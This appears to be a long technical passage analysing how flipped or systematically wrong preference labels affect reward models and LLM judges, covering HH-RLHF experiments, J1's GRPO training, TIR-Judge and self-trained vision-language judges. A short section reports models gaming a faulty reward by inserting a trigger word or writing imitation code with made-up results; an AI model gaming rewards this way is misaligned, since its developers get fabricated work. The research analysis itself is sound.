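Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and someone then flips each label with probability e. A label favors A if the person chose A and the label stayed as it was, or if the person chose B and the label changed. The probability of this is

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

which is the same as

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random, and e is below one half, most labels still favor the better answer. The flips multiply its lead over the other answer by 1 − 2e. With 20% of labels flipped, an answer that was preferred 90% of the time appears to be preferred 74% of the time.

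Measuring a smaller lead with the same precision takes more labels. For nearly even pairs, it takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many, where e is the fraction of labels flipped.

| Labels flipped | Share of the lead that remains | A 90% preference appears as | Labels needed, relative to clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 74% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 66% | 6.3 times |
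| 40% | 0.2 | 58% | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 54% | 100 times |

Clear pairs need a larger increase in labels to make up for flips, because clean labels on them vary so little. At p = 0.9, flipping 20% of the labels means nearly six times as many are needed.

Some researchers replace labels at random instead of flipping them. With only two options, a random replacement matches the old label half the time, so replacing 40% of the labels flips only 20% of the full set. A reward model that tolerates 50% replacement has therefore been shown to tolerate only 25% flipped labels.

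A reward model expresses these probabilities as score differences. If it fits the labels perfectly, its reward margin for a pair is ln(p′/(1 − p′)). For a 90% preference, the margin is 2.20 with clean labels and 1.05 with 20% flips. No margin can exceed ln((1 − e)/e), which is 1.39 at 20% flips, so the largest margins shrink the most. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives the reverse calculation, which recovers the clean margin from the noisy one when e is known. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also trained a reward model on a single pair with noisy labels. Its predicted probability settled near 0.8 with 20% flips and near 0.6 with 40%, matching the formula.

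Smaller margins do not necessarily make a reward model worse at choosing between answers, because it only has to put them in the right order, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Their analysis assumes that labels are right at least half the time for every size of quality gap, and more often when the gap is larger.

The formula treats each pair separately, but a reward model gives each answer a single score. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. With clean labels, the two margins of 2.20 add up to 4.39 for A against C. With 20% flips, the three margins should be 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, but the first two add up to 2.10, so no set of scores fits all three. The trained scores are therefore a compromise. The order stays correct in this example, but if some answers are compared mostly with strong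 answers and others mostly with weak ones, a compromise could rank two close answers in the wrong order.

### Flipping the labels of HH-RLHF

Wu, whose study of swapped human choices was described earlier, also ran the main recent experiment on reward models trained with flipped labels. It used the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random. Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times at each flip rate and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) three times, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels. The smaller model's results were as follows.

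| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Loss as a share of the lead over guessing | Test pairs ranked differently than without flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% | 11.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% | not stated |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% | 43.7% |

With 50% of the labels flipped, the labels contain no information, and accuracy fell to chance. The model's accuracy without flips must therefore have been about 67%, and flipping 30% of the labels reduced its margin above chance by about a quarter.

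That loss is roughly what you would expect from the arithmetic. With 30% flips, 160,800 labels are worth about 26,000 clean ones, or 16% of the dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that a reward model trained on 10–25% of HH-RLHF reached 95% of the accuracy it got from the full dataset. Wu's smaller model kept about 93% of its accuracy.

With 10% of the training labels flipped, accuracy hardly changed, but 11.3% of the test pairs changed order. Measured against the test labels, about 6% must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The flips may not have caused all of these changes, because two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points also disagree on some pairs. Wu does not report how often this happens.

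A direct statistical comparison with the model trained on unflipped labels detected 10% flips in 64% of cases and 20% flips every time. But a developer who has only the noisy dataset can't train a clean model for comparison.

HH-RLHF also contains errors of its own, which Wu estimates at 10–15% of labels. Wu describes the flips as additive to these errors, but the combined rate is lower than the sum because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If 12% of labels are wrong to begin with, flipping 20% of all labels at random brings the total to 27%.

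Wu also reports that the models relied more on length as noise increased, with the correlation between length and reward rising from 0.16 to 0.39. But these figures use different measures of correlation. On the first measure, the correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% flips and fell to 0.15 with 50%. The 0.39 is how closely the ranking from the model trained with 50% flips followed length. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information about length, so this correlation must have come from the model itself or from chance.

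### What the smaller margins mean

Wu fitted a curve to the average reward margins and found that they halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy changed little at these rates, so Wu treats the shrinking margin as damage that the usual accuracy test misses.

Random flips should shrink a reward model's margins even if every pair keeps its order. For a model that fits the labels perfectly, the margin halves at 25% flips for a close pair, about 19% for a 90% preference, and about 15% for a 95% preference. The smaller model's margin halved at 16.3%, which is within this range but a little low for a model that was right on only two thirds of pairs, perhaps because the model trained without flips was overconfident.

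In reward models trained on UltraFeedback, Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of labels reduced calibration error, the gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, from 0.183 to 0.086. The predictions moved towards 50%, closer to the models' real accuracy. This shows that a large margin between two responses' scores is not good in itself. The lower error doesn't make the noisy models better, though, since a model that always answers 50% would have no calibration error.

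The larger model's 32.6% is harder to explain, because a perfect fit would halve the average margin by the time 25% of labels were flipped, if not sooner. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise. However, Wu trained no models at flip rates between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

Smaller margins can matter in reinforcement learning, which usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original chat model. If all rewards shrink, the penalty has more influence. A developer can correct uniform shrinkage by scaling up the scores or lowering the penalty, but neither change will fix responses ranked in the wrong order.

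### Close pairs and clear pairs

In a further test, Wu flipped the labels of the 30% of pairs with either the smallest or the largest margins. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models. In the smaller model, it changed the order of 40% of test pairs, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the large-margin pairs changed the order of 23%, about the same as flipping 30% of labels at random.

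This result is surprising because a simple reward model should behave the opposite way. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of features, and the quality gaps between answers follow a normal distribution. The 30% of pairs closest in quality then contain about 7% of the total quality gap, and the 30% furthest apart contain about 58%. Flipping the labels on the closest pairs would remove about a seventh of the initial training signal. Flipping them on the furthest pairs would more than cancel the signal, and the model would start to rank answers backwards.

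Real networks are more complicated, and Wu doesn't say which model's margins defined the close pairs. If the margins were signed, the pairs with the lowest margins would be those where that model disagreed with the label. Flipping the labels should have made those pairs easier to learn, so signed margins don't explain the damage either.

By contrast, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that random flips and errors that fell mostly on close pairs did similar harm at the same noise rate. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs, added errors, and trained a smaller language model on the labels with direct preference optimization.

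Gao and colleagues' close-pair errors left the labels right at least half the time for any given gap, but Wu reversed every label in the selected group. This gave the models a consistent wrong signal and broke the assumption that Sun and colleagues make. We may therefore learn more from Wu's test about consistent errors than about the ordinary mistakes people make on close calls. Someone should repeat it with only some of the close pairs flipped.

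### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Wu tested this by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, having each reward model pick one per prompt, and scoring the picks with a "gold" model. The gold score rose by 0.335 when the reward model had been trained without flipped labels, and by almost nothing when half its labels had been flipped. The loss at 50% was inevitable, because a reward model can't learn which answers are better from labels that are wrong half the time.

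Wu's gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, so the test measured how much the other models agreed with it. Any mistakes it had learned from HH-RLHF counted as correct. The comparison also favored the choosing model trained without flips, because that model had learned from the same labels as the gold model.

Wu also reports that the score each reward model gave its chosen answer rose as it chose from more answers, even with 50% of labels flipped, and calls this an illusion of optimization. A rising score isn't evidence of progress, with or without label noise, because going from 32 answers to 64 can't lower the highest score.

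As an outside check, Wang and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 compared that pick with the chat model's ordinary answer. A win rate of 50% means picking brought no benefit. These are the results for standard training.

| Model and task | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
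| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

The win rate fell by 2 to 8 points with 20% of labels flipped, and by 10 to 20 points with 40% flipped. On dialogue, the smaller model's choices with 40% of labels flipped were worse than the ordinary answer, although in theory it should still have learned the correct order. The dialogue data came from HH-RLHF, which already contains wrong labels, so the total share of wrong labels was closer to half. The model may not have had enough pairs to learn such a weak signal.

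In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a separate gold model with 70 billion parameters both to label comparisons and to score answers. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 answers. Without noise, the highest gold reward achievable this way grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

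A repeat of the experiment used noisy labels, where the worse answer could win with a probability that depended on the gap in gold scores. In the largest dataset, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The same kind of curve still fitted well, explaining about 95–96% of the variation instead of 99%. The noise could still have done harm, because a curve can keep its shape while the rewards are lower throughout. The errors also fell mainly on close pairs, where choosing the worse answer lowers the gold score only slightly.

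The curve's slow growth helps explain why large datasets tolerate noise. By the earlier arithmetic, 300,000 comparisons with 20% random flips are worth about 108,000 clean ones. On a curve of this shape, that reduction would remove about a seventh of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

### How robust reward models are in other tests

The belief that reward models tolerate heavy noise comes largely from Shen and colleagues' 2024 experiments. They flipped labels in four datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They write that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, but in their table the models keep only 78.9% to 95.4% of their peak accuracy at 30%.

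Percentages of peak accuracy also make the losses look smaller than they are. If a model's peak is 70%, guessing, which is right 50% of the time, achieves 71% of that peak. The lowest figure, 78.9%, came from Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF. With a peak of 70%, that would mean 55% accuracy, and the model would have lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing. This model was larger than either of Wu's, so size alone doesn't guarantee tolerance to noise.

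In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, adding noise did more harm when there was already a lot of it. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30. This is probably because the value of each label falls sharply as noise approaches 50%, as shown in the table of label requirements. The trained model still beat its starting point more often than not with 45% noise, but not with 50%.

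In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2, whose labels record which answer people preferred and how strongly, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They replaced some of the labels with levels drawn at random and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If the original label favors one answer, its replacement has a 3 in 7 chance of favoring the other and a 1 in 7 chance of being a tie, so fewer than half of the replacements reverse the preference.

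| Labels replaced | Expected share reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

With 25% replacement, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues say that it matched the baseline overall. Scores in individual categories were erratic. The reasoning score fell from 80.4 to 61.9 with 50% replacement, rose to 72.4 with 75%, and was still 66.8 when every label was random. A model can evidently do fairly well on some test pairs because of tendencies it didn't learn from the labels.

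In the same study, Afsharrad and colleagues also tested "systematic shift noise", which moved labels one level up or down at random. A slight preference could become a tie or a stronger preference, but it could never change sides. The results barely changed even when they shifted every label. The test shows that a reward model can cope with imprecise strength ratings, but it has little bearing on reversed pairs or on errors that all point the same way.

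### When wrong labels share a feature

Suppose a recipe always marks a larger model's answer as better than a smaller model's. 15% of the prompts ask for a single sentence, and for these the shorter answer is always better. But the larger model writes the longer answer in 60% of those pairs, so the recipe mislabels them. If all other labels are right, only 9% of the dataset is mislabeled (0.15 × 0.6).

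If these errors were random, they would shrink the better answer's lead by 18% without changing which answer ranks higher. But here the labels favor the longer answer in most of the pairs whose prompts ask for one sentence. A reward model that can identify these prompts, but has no better way to predict the label, will learn to prefer the longer answer for all of them. It then ranks 15% of pairs wrongly, although only 9% of the labels are wrong. More data generated the same way would not correct these rankings and would make the model more confident in them.

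A test set built the same way would also reward this mistake. The model agrees with the labels on 94% of pairs (the 85% outside the group and the 9% with reversed labels), while a perfect model would agree on only 91%. A developer choosing between them by pairwise accuracy would therefore choose the worse model.

The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they outnumber correct ones within a group that the model can recognise. Wang and colleagues note that their derivation works pair by pair, so the noise rate can vary between pairs but must stay below one half for each. Their corrected loss has the same limit. The missing clarifications in the RankJudge audit show how far one group's error rate can differ from the average, although those pairs were not necessarily reversed.

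A bias in the labels can reverse the ranking of close pairs even when most labels in every group are right. Suppose a fifth of all labels go to the longer answer regardless of quality. If people prefer the longer answer with probability p, it gets the label with probability 0.8p + 0.2. A 40% preference for the longer answer then becomes 52%, which ranks it first, even though only 12% of the labels for such pairs have changed. Flipping 20% of the labels at random would have raised the 40% only to 44%, leaving the shorter answer ahead.

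*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tests flips that depend on features of the answers, such as their length. The accuracy of standard direct preference optimization fell rapidly as the flip rate rose, and faster on the dataset with the larger gap between answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that reinforcement learning later amplifies a reward model's errors because the chat model learns to exploit them. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise in the training reward.

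An audit can find errors like those in the one-sentence example if it checks each type of request separately. A random sample of 200 pairs would include about 30 requests for a single sentence, and about 18 of those would have reversed labels. Auditors who reported only the overall error rate of 9% would have no reason to suspect that the model was learning the wrong rule.

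## J1: reinforcement learning when the reward comes from a constructed label

J1, a judge Meta introduced in 2025, learns from the same kind of altered-instruction pairs as the Self-Taught Evaluator, but by reinforcement learning. The model judges each pair several times and receives a reward for each verdict that matches the label. If the label is reversed, the model is rewarded for wrong verdicts. It learns nothing from a pair on which all its verdicts agree, so the harm from reversed labels depends on how often its verdicts on a pair differ.

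### The training data and the rewards

*J1* reuses the 22,000 pairs that Saha and colleagues built for their judge, EvalPlanner. Of these, 17,000 use WildChat prompts and have constructed labels. The other 5,000 use competition problems from the MATH dataset, and the answer marked worse is an attempt that did not reach the known solution.

The developers trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each step the model writes five judgments per prompt, and each judgment earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training then makes judgments with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The paper calls this reward verifiable, but a program can verify only that the verdict matches the label, which may itself be wrong.

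Each batch contains every pair in both orders, which allows a stricter reward that is 1 only if the judge matches the label in both orders. The main results come from judges trained on both orders without the stricter reward.

| Benchmark | 8B, before training | 8B, after | 70B, before training | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness (right against wrong answers) | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
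| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |

The smaller J1 beat the EvalPlanner of the same size on every benchmark, and the larger J1 beat its counterpart on every benchmark except RewardBench. Both methods used the same pairs, so better labels can't explain the difference.

The larger judge improved by only 0.4 points on human votes, although more than three quarters of its training pairs came from real users' requests. It improved much more on tests that resemble its training data. Its score rose from 73.1 to 86.0 on the mathematical part of PPE, and from 77.4 to 90.1 on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, which include LLMBar's altered-instruction pairs. The human votes may leave little room for improvement, since the far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.0 on them.

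*J1* reports no audit of the labels and no comparison of judges trained on only one of the two sources, so we can't tell how much the WildChat pairs contributed or whether their wrong labels worsened the judge's performance.

Some of the improvement may not depend on the labels, because a judge can learn to finish its judgments properly even if many labels are wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges on a stronger model's scores, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The GRPO stage helped mainly by reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%.

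### What one wrong label does to an update

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes a judgment up or down. If r is the reward of one judgment, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the earlier pair about three rivers in Germany, the answer marked better includes the Seine. Suppose the judge writes ten judgments, and in eight of them it notices the error and chooses the other answer. The mean reward would be 0.8 with a correct label, but it is 0.2 with the reversed one. The standard deviation is 0.4 in both cases.

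| Verdict | Judgments | Advantage with a correct label | Advantage with the reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 2 | −2 | +2 |

The two wrong judgments each get an advantage of +2, which applies to their reasoning as well as their verdict. Every advantage is the negative of what a correct label would have given. A split of four right and one wrong among J1's five judgments gives the same advantages.

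*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) proves that, for any group of right-or-wrong rewards, reversing all the rewards with probability p multiplies the expected advantages by 1 − 2p. Random flips in a reward model's labels have the same factor, so the average update still points in the right direction when p is below one half. This holds only approximately in practice, because GRPO also clips large changes to the model.

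If all ten judgments agree, every reward is the same and every advantage is zero, so the judge learns nothing from the pair, whether the label is right or wrong. If a share q of the judgments receive the reward, the positive advantages in a group of ten add up to 10√(q(1 − q)), which is 5 for an even split, 4 for eight against two and 3 for nine against one. Wrong labels therefore do the most harm on pairs where the judge is undecided, whereas in an ordinary reward model they have the strongest effect on pairs that the model confidently ranks correctly.

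If a judge is right 95% of the time on a pair and its mistakes are independent, all five verdicts in a group will be right 77% of the time. A reversed label on such a pair usually has no effect, because the judge learns only from groups with split verdicts. But wrong labels are probably more common on difficult pairs, where verdicts are split more often. Suppose 10% of labels are reversed, and the judge's verdicts are split on 70% of the reversed pairs but only 40% of the others. Reversed pairs then make up 16% of the pairs that change the judge.

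The judge may also make the same mistake that produced the label. If eight of the ten judgments overlook the Seine, each of those gets +0.5 and the two that caught it get −2. Training then removes the remaining correct verdicts and leaves the judge confident in the wrong one. Once all ten judgments agree, the pair has no further effect.

### Why agreement across orders doesn't expose a reversed label

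The stricter reward detects verdicts that change when the answers swap places. A reversed label is wrong in both orders, so a judge has to be wrong both times to earn the reward. A judge that is right both times earns nothing, just like one that is wrong both times about a correctly labeled pair, so developers can't tell from the rewards whether the judge or the label is at fault.

The stricter reward can still reduce the effect of some wrong labels. If the judge is right 80% of the time in each order and its mistakes are independent, it is rewarded for agreeing with a reversed label in only 4% of cases instead of 20%. If it makes the same mistake in both orders, the stricter reward does not help.

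In *J1*'s test on PPE Correctness, the stricter reward made the 8B judge more consistent but not more accurate. The share of verdicts that changed when the responses were swapped fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. But the share it got wrong in both orders also rose, from at most 24% to about 27%, and its average accuracy in a single order fell from 58.8% to 58.3%. On JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, average accuracy rose by about a point.

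Small differences between J1's variants may be chance. Another variant adds a negative reward for wrong verdicts. If every verdict is either right or wrong, this doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Yet the score on FollowBenchEval, a test with 205 pairs, fell from 48.3 to 42.0, and the JudgeBench score rose from 42.0 to 44.9. Unless unreadable verdicts made the difference, two equivalent training runs can vary by this much.

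Consistency can also mean that a judge's separate scores for two answers agree with its direct comparison of them. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewards this kind of consistency. Its judge matched 76.8% of human labels, compared with 74.5% without the reinforcement learning stage. This reward can't identify a reversed label either, because a judge can make the same mistake in its scores and its comparison.

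### Experiments with wrong rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, most of them on mathematical tasks. It concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can stall training or ruin the model.

Four sets of experiments show the range of results. Plesner and colleagues trained models to write short Python programs and reversed all the rewards for randomly chosen problems. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, did much the same with maths questions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, and then real annotation errors in a dataset of database queries. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and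 colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals while systematically rewarding certain wrong answers.

| Experiment | Task | Error in the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Programming | Random, 20% or 30% of groups reversed | Less than 1 point lost at 20%, 2 points at 30% |
| Lv and colleagues | Mathematics | Random, 40% of questions reversed | 72.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, against 75.9% with clean rewards |
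| *Noisy Data is Destructive* | Mathematics | The model's own wrong answers | 1.5 points lost with 10% wrong, 9.8 with 100% |
| *Noisy Data is Destructive* | Database queries | Human errors in 62% of examples | 5.7 to 12.1 points lost |
| Egashira and colleagues | Arithmetic | Any answer containing "python" earns the reward | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

*Noisy Data is Destructive* calls earlier claims of robustness invalid, partly because at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one earlier dataset were right. But at the noise rates we might expect in constructed pairs, its results are close to those of Plesner and colleagues. The 1.5-point loss it reports at 10% noise is well within Plesner and colleagues' uncertainty range, which at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The disagreement is mostly about higher noise rates and different kinds of error.

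Random errors can also do harm. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, and J1's smaller judge starts from the instruction-tuned version of that model. Gupta and Joshi also cite losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips, depending largely on the model. They add that random errors can permanently lower the final accuracy when training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Only the smaller of the two J1 judges was trained with such a penalty.

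#### What may carry over to judges

Reversing the rewards of a whole group is the closest match to reversing a preference pair, because the pair's label affects every judgment of it. It also does less harm than scattered errors. Plesner and colleagues' main model reached a best score of 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 when they reversed the rewards of 10% of whole groups, and 0.864 when they reversed those of 10% of individual programs.

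However, the experiments drew new errors each time a problem came up. At 20% noise, a problem that the model sees ten times gets correct rewards about eight times. A reversed pair in a fixed dataset gets wrong rewards every time, so only other pairs can counter its effect. The experiments may therefore understate the harm of wrong labels over several passes through the data.

Experiments with wrong reference answers in mathematics are a poorer guide to training judges. If the reference is wrong, most attempts fail to match it, and the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all go unrewarded. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that used its own most common answer as the reference. At the start, only 37% of these references were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong reference. This also explains why a model trained entirely on wrong mathematical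 answers could end up only about 10 points below one trained on clean data. A judge has only two verdicts, so a reversed label makes every reward for the pair wrong, and a judge trained entirely on reversed labels would learn to prefer worse answers.

Multiple-choice questions are closer to a judge's task. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 250 graduate-level science questions and tested it on 198 others. Its best score was 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed, up from 0.540 before training. They ran each version only once, and the whole improvement is about 12 questions, so they could easily have missed a moderate drop in score.

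#### Errors a model can exploit

In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the harm depended on what the model had to do to earn a false reward. When any answer containing "Certainly" was rewarded, the model mostly kept its correct working and added the word. Its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, by Gupta and Joshi's account, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Very few answers may contain such a word when training begins, so the initial error rate is a poor predictor of the later harm.

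J1's reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge can't earn it by adding a word to its reasoning. But the judge can exploit wrong labels that share a feature, like those for the one-sentence requests in the previous section. Egashira and colleagues' models did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This fits the earlier point that wrong labels like these mislead a model mainly where they outnumber correct ones.

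A rising training reward wouldn't reveal wrong labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive*, the model earned 149% more reward on wrong answers than on correct ones, because the wrong answers were its own and easy for it to reproduce. A judge whose mistakes match the errors in its labels could also earn high rewards.

### TIR-Judge and labels that a program can check

Where they can, some developers use tasks with checkable answers instead of altered instructions. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of TIR-Judge, a judge that can write and run Python code before giving its verdict. For example, if a request requires at least 40 uses of the letter O, the judge can count them.

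About 55% of its 26,000 training examples have labels from known solutions or from programs that check whether an answer follows instructions. The rest come from existing preference datasets, including the human-rated HelpSteer3, from which Xu and colleagues kept only pairs where one answer was clearly better. A verdict gets a reward only if it matches the label, and gets the full reward only if its format and use of code are also acceptable. Training skips groups in which all or none of the verdicts match the label, so a reversed label has no effect when every verdict disagrees with it.

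Labels can be wrong even when answers can be checked automatically. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but typically reject 7–14% of correct ones, so a large share of the rejected answers can be correct. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most of these had been rejected because the checker couldn't handle their language, format or notation. If a developer pairs such an answer with an accepted one, both final answers are correct, and the label may teach the judge to prefer a particular notation. The pair is usually ambiguous rather than reversed, because a reversed pair would also require the checker to accept a wrong answer, which is rare.

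On PPE Correctness, the 8B TIR-Judge trained without a teacher model scored 75.7, compared with 59.2 for the 8B J1. But TIR-Judge started from Qwen3-8B, which scored 65.5, while J1 started from a Llama model that scored 54.7, so TIR-Judge gained 10.2 points and J1 gained 4.5. On RewardBench, J1 gained 16.2 points, while TIR-Judge, which started much higher, gained only 2.1. The two judges also differ in their tasks and in their access to code, so these gains don't show which labels were better.

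Xu and colleagues tested the effect of code by training another judge on the same data without it. The judge with code did better on reasoning and on following instructions, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety in RM-Bench. Judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning did poorly on other tasks, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to too few examples that called for code. The chat labels came from people and many of the reasoning labels came from programs, so this comparison changed the source of the labels along with the task.

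None of these experiments varied the accuracy of the labels while keeping the pairs the same. TIR-Judge's instruction-following pairs would suit such a test because programs can recheck their labels. Developers could train one judge with 10% of the labels reversed at random, and another with the same number reversed only among pairs where the worse answer is longer. Any extra loss of accuracy in the second judge would come from the pattern of the errors, since the noise rate would be the same.

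## A self-trained vision-language judge: majority answers against known correct answers

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained a vision-language model to judge answers about images. In two test categories, the judge did better when the preferred answer in each training pair was the one the model gave most often than when it was chosen to match a known correct answer. This was true even though some of the most frequent answers must have been wrong; they don't report how many.

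### How the model makes its pairs

The researchers, most of them at Meta, used Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open model with 11 billion parameters that reads images and text. The model wrote the answers, made some of them worse and judged the resulting pairs, without help from people or stronger models. The roughly 100,000 prompts came from LLaVA-OneVision, a large collection of image tasks.

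For open questions, such as a request to describe a picture, the model writes two separate descriptions. One stays unchanged and gets the "better" label. In the other, the model replaces one or two details but keeps the length and style.

The untouched description may contain mistakes that the altered one doesn't, because the two started as different texts. For example, the untouched description might mention a dog that isn't in the picture, while the other was accurate until the model changed a red car to blue. Each then has one error, so neither is clearly better. The prompts also call for "alternative details" without requiring them to be false, so a change can leave a description accurate or even correct a mistake.

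Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, avoid part of this problem by editing a single caption. A program changes "a red fence" to "a blue fence", for example, so any other mistake in the caption appears in both versions. In a simplified model of such pairs, they show that training still recovers the right order if more than half of the originals are right. If a share η is right, the margin in favor of the right version is ln(η/(1 − η)), which is 2.2 at 90% and zero at 50%. Occasional mistakes therefore do limited harm, but the judge would learn the wrong order for details the model usually gets wrong.

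The model answers each closed question, one whose answer is a number, an option or a short phrase, 16 times. If at least 5 of the 16 answers agree, the most common answer gets the "better" label and a randomly chosen different answer gets the "worse" label. When the most common answer is wrong, the pair is reversed if the other answer is right and ambiguous if both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the pair is always reversed when the most common answer is wrong.

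### How often a majority is wrong

Voting helps only if the model's most likely answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with two possible answers, the vote favors the wrong one whenever single samples are right less than half the time. With 15 samples, the majority is right 79% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only 21% if each has a 40% chance. In the second case, taking more samples makes the majority even less likely to be right, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found for small models on hard science questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

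The five-vote minimum filters out almost no majority answers on multiple-choice questions. With two or three options, one of them always gets at least six of the 16 votes. With four options, the rule rejects only an exact four-way tie, which would occur about 1.5% of the time even if the model guessed at random. The minimum matters mainly when the answer is a number or short phrase, because the votes can then be spread over many different answers.

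Five votes are also weak evidence. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), which tested a model on mathematics, the chance that the majority was right fell almost linearly as its number of votes fell. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that the share of votes needed to rule out a wrong winner depends on how widely the wrong answers scatter. For three vision-language models answering questions about charts, that share was typically between two thirds and three quarters, which would be 11 or 12 votes out of 16.

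Lin and colleagues also tried other minimum vote counts. A minimum of three gave about the same final performance as five but needed more training data, and a minimum of eight left too few pairs. The doubtful pairs with three or four votes therefore seem to have had little effect on performance.

They had the correct answers for their comparison, so they could have counted how often the majority answer was wrong, but they don't report this. In Khanbayov and Kurban's chart tests, the majority answer from eight samples was right on only 56–64% of questions. Li, Fan and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model's majority answer was wrong on 32% of a set of hard questions. The LLaVA-OneVision questions may well be easier than either set.

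### What the both-order check removes

The current judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the pair enters the training data only if both verdicts match the label. The judge then trains on its own reasoning for those verdicts. Each round continues from the previous judge, so an error learned from a wrong label can persist. The Self-Taught Evaluators recipe instead restarts from the same model each round.

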